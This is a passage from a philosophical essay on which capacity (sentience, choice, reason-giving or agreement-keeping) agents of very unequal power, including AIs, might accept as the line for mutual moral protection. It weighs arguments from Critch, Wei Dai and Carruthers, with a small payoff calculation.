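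The insurance argument has the same strengths and limits as the calculation with s. Even a small chance of becoming powerless can make the contract worthwhile, but an agent with reliable backups and no rivals may consider its own chance close to zero. It could also agree that everyone else would want the contract and still decline to take on the obligations.

Other readers doubted that the norms would apply to beings far below the agents that devise them. One thought that coordination made obvious sense only between beings within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power, and perhaps only if they could communicate or adjust to each other's strategies. This reader wanted a more compelling reason to apply such norms to grass. Critch answered that the boundaries of grass matter very little but should still count for something. That small weight may stop C from destroying A for no reason,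 but it would not stop C from taking A's land for a modest gain.

An agent's influence over another's decision also shrinks as the two become less alike. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* accepts this in its explanation of how agents across a very large universe might cooperate without contact. If D reasons in ways that C cannot imagine, C may learn almost nothing about where D will put the line from its own choice to put it below A.

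Wei Dai pointed out that people who use AI agents to write software often terminate an agent that has gone wrong and reclaim its resources. A civilisation of such agents, all serving one central superintelligence, might approve of taking resources without permission or never consider it a moral issue. Critch replied that if someone constantly intervenes in what an agent produces, it may be more accurate to treat the two as one larger agent, whose boundaries nobody has crossed. This seems reasonable for software tools, but if C controlled A's life closely enough, C could misuse the argument by declaring A a part of itself and denying that A had any boundaries to respect.

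### Four candidate lines

A number such as 8 is a poor focal point because it would not stand out to agents that measure capacity on different scales. They are more likely to agree on a line based on a recognisable ability. Four candidates have come up repeatedly in arguments about moral status and cooperation: feeling, making choices, giving and heeding reasons, and keeping agreements. The table compares them as terms that A, C and D might accept and does not address whether any of them is the true ground of moral status.

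| Line | Would unlike agents think of it? | Can they check it? | How a strong agent might redefine it | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Probably, if they can feel | Very hard in unfamiliar minds | Count only rich or intense feelings | Agents that feel nothing, however capable |
| Making choices | Yes, since they are choosing a line | Often, by watching behaviour | Dismiss simple choices as reflexes | Newborns and the simplest animals |
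| Giving and heeding reasons | Yes, if they reason about norms | Yes, if they can communicate | Require reasons that A cannot follow | Infants, nearly all animals and some disabled people |
| Keeping agreements | Yes, if they want to cooperate | Only from a record of past conduct | Offer terms that A cannot keep | Those who cannot make agreements, and those who break them |

A line at sentience would protect the most vulnerable beings, but it may be the hardest to get everyone to accept. If C feels nothing, this line leaves C unprotected from D while requiring C to protect A, so C would have no selfish reason to agree to it. Even a sentient C could not easily tell which unfamiliar beings feel, and it could use that doubt to exclude A.

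Choice-making avoids the first difficulty, because any agent deciding where to put the line is making a choice. Drescher's argument about weaker agents uses this threshold for a similar reason. But there are many degrees between a reflex and a considered decision. D might predict everything C does and conclude that C merely reacts, as people often conclude about insects. C would therefore want a broad definition of choice if it feared D, and a narrow one if it wanted A's land.

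The ability to give and heed reasons is harder to dismiss in this way. If A objects to C's plan and C answers, C has already treated A as something it can reason with. The ability is also useful to C, since an agent that heeds reasons may stop doing harm when C explains the problem. To establish that A has this ability, C would have to see whether A changes its behaviour in response to good reasons, including when changing is inconvenient, because an agent can argue fluently without letting arguments affect its conduct.

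Keeping agreements is the most directly useful line for cooperation, and it differs from the others because an agent can be able to keep agreements and still break them. If the line required only the ability, it would protect habitual cheats. Requiring agents to actually keep their agreements would exclude cheats, but the line would no longer be a threshold of capacity, and a highly intelligent C could fall below it. This requirement would also put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no record. C could exploit this by refusing to make any agreement with A and then pointing out that A had never kept one. C could also design agreements that only very fast or powerful agents could honour.

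Carruthers's slippery-slope argument shows why the line should be hard to redefine. *Contractualism and Animals* accepts that a theory could coherently give rights only to rational agents, or more rights to more rational ones. But Carruthers thinks people would abuse such a rule. Once they are used to withholding rights from some humans, they may start to withhold them from people they consider unintelligent or deviant. Since most people don't think very theoretically, rational contractors should choose a rule that is stable and easy to understand. The boundary between humans and other animals is sharp, so Carruthers recommends giving all humans the same basic rights.

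A version of this rule might suit A and C, because it would protect every member of any species whose normal members can give and heed reasons. A's infants would be protected, and C could not exclude individual members of A's species by giving them harder tests. But the argument for the rule rests on the danger to rational agents. C has little reason to worry that denying protection to A's infants will lead someone to deny it to C, unless D is likely to move from excluding infants to excluding rational agents. An artificial agent might also belong to no species, in which case the rule would not settle whether it was protected.

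Carruthers adds that a society which denied moral standing to infants would be unstable, because parents would resist with violence. That gives humans a reason to protect one another's children, but it gives C a reason to protect A's children only if A's resistance could harm C. Even among humans, the argument gives only weak support for granting animals moral standing. Carruthers thinks people are usually less attached to their pets than to their relatives, and that pet-keeping may be a product of particular cultures.

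The ability to give and heed reasons is probably the best of the four for a main line, since agents that try to justify a line to one another are already using that ability. It would also be a natural stopping place, so those above it could abandon everyone below it without much fear that the line would move again, just as the three stronger agents could abandon the agent at 1.

The agents might still agree to give those below the line some weaker protection, because it would require less of the stronger agents. In the four-agent example with the line at 10, suppose that a ban on needless cruelty lowers each stronger agent's payoff by 0.1 and cuts the weakest agent's loss from 30 to 15. An agent with a chance s of ending up weakest gains from the ban if 15s is greater than 0.1(1 − s). This holds when s is above about 0.7 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for full protection. But an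 agent that cannot suffer may see no value in protection from cruelty, and would then need another reason to accept even a loss of 0.1.
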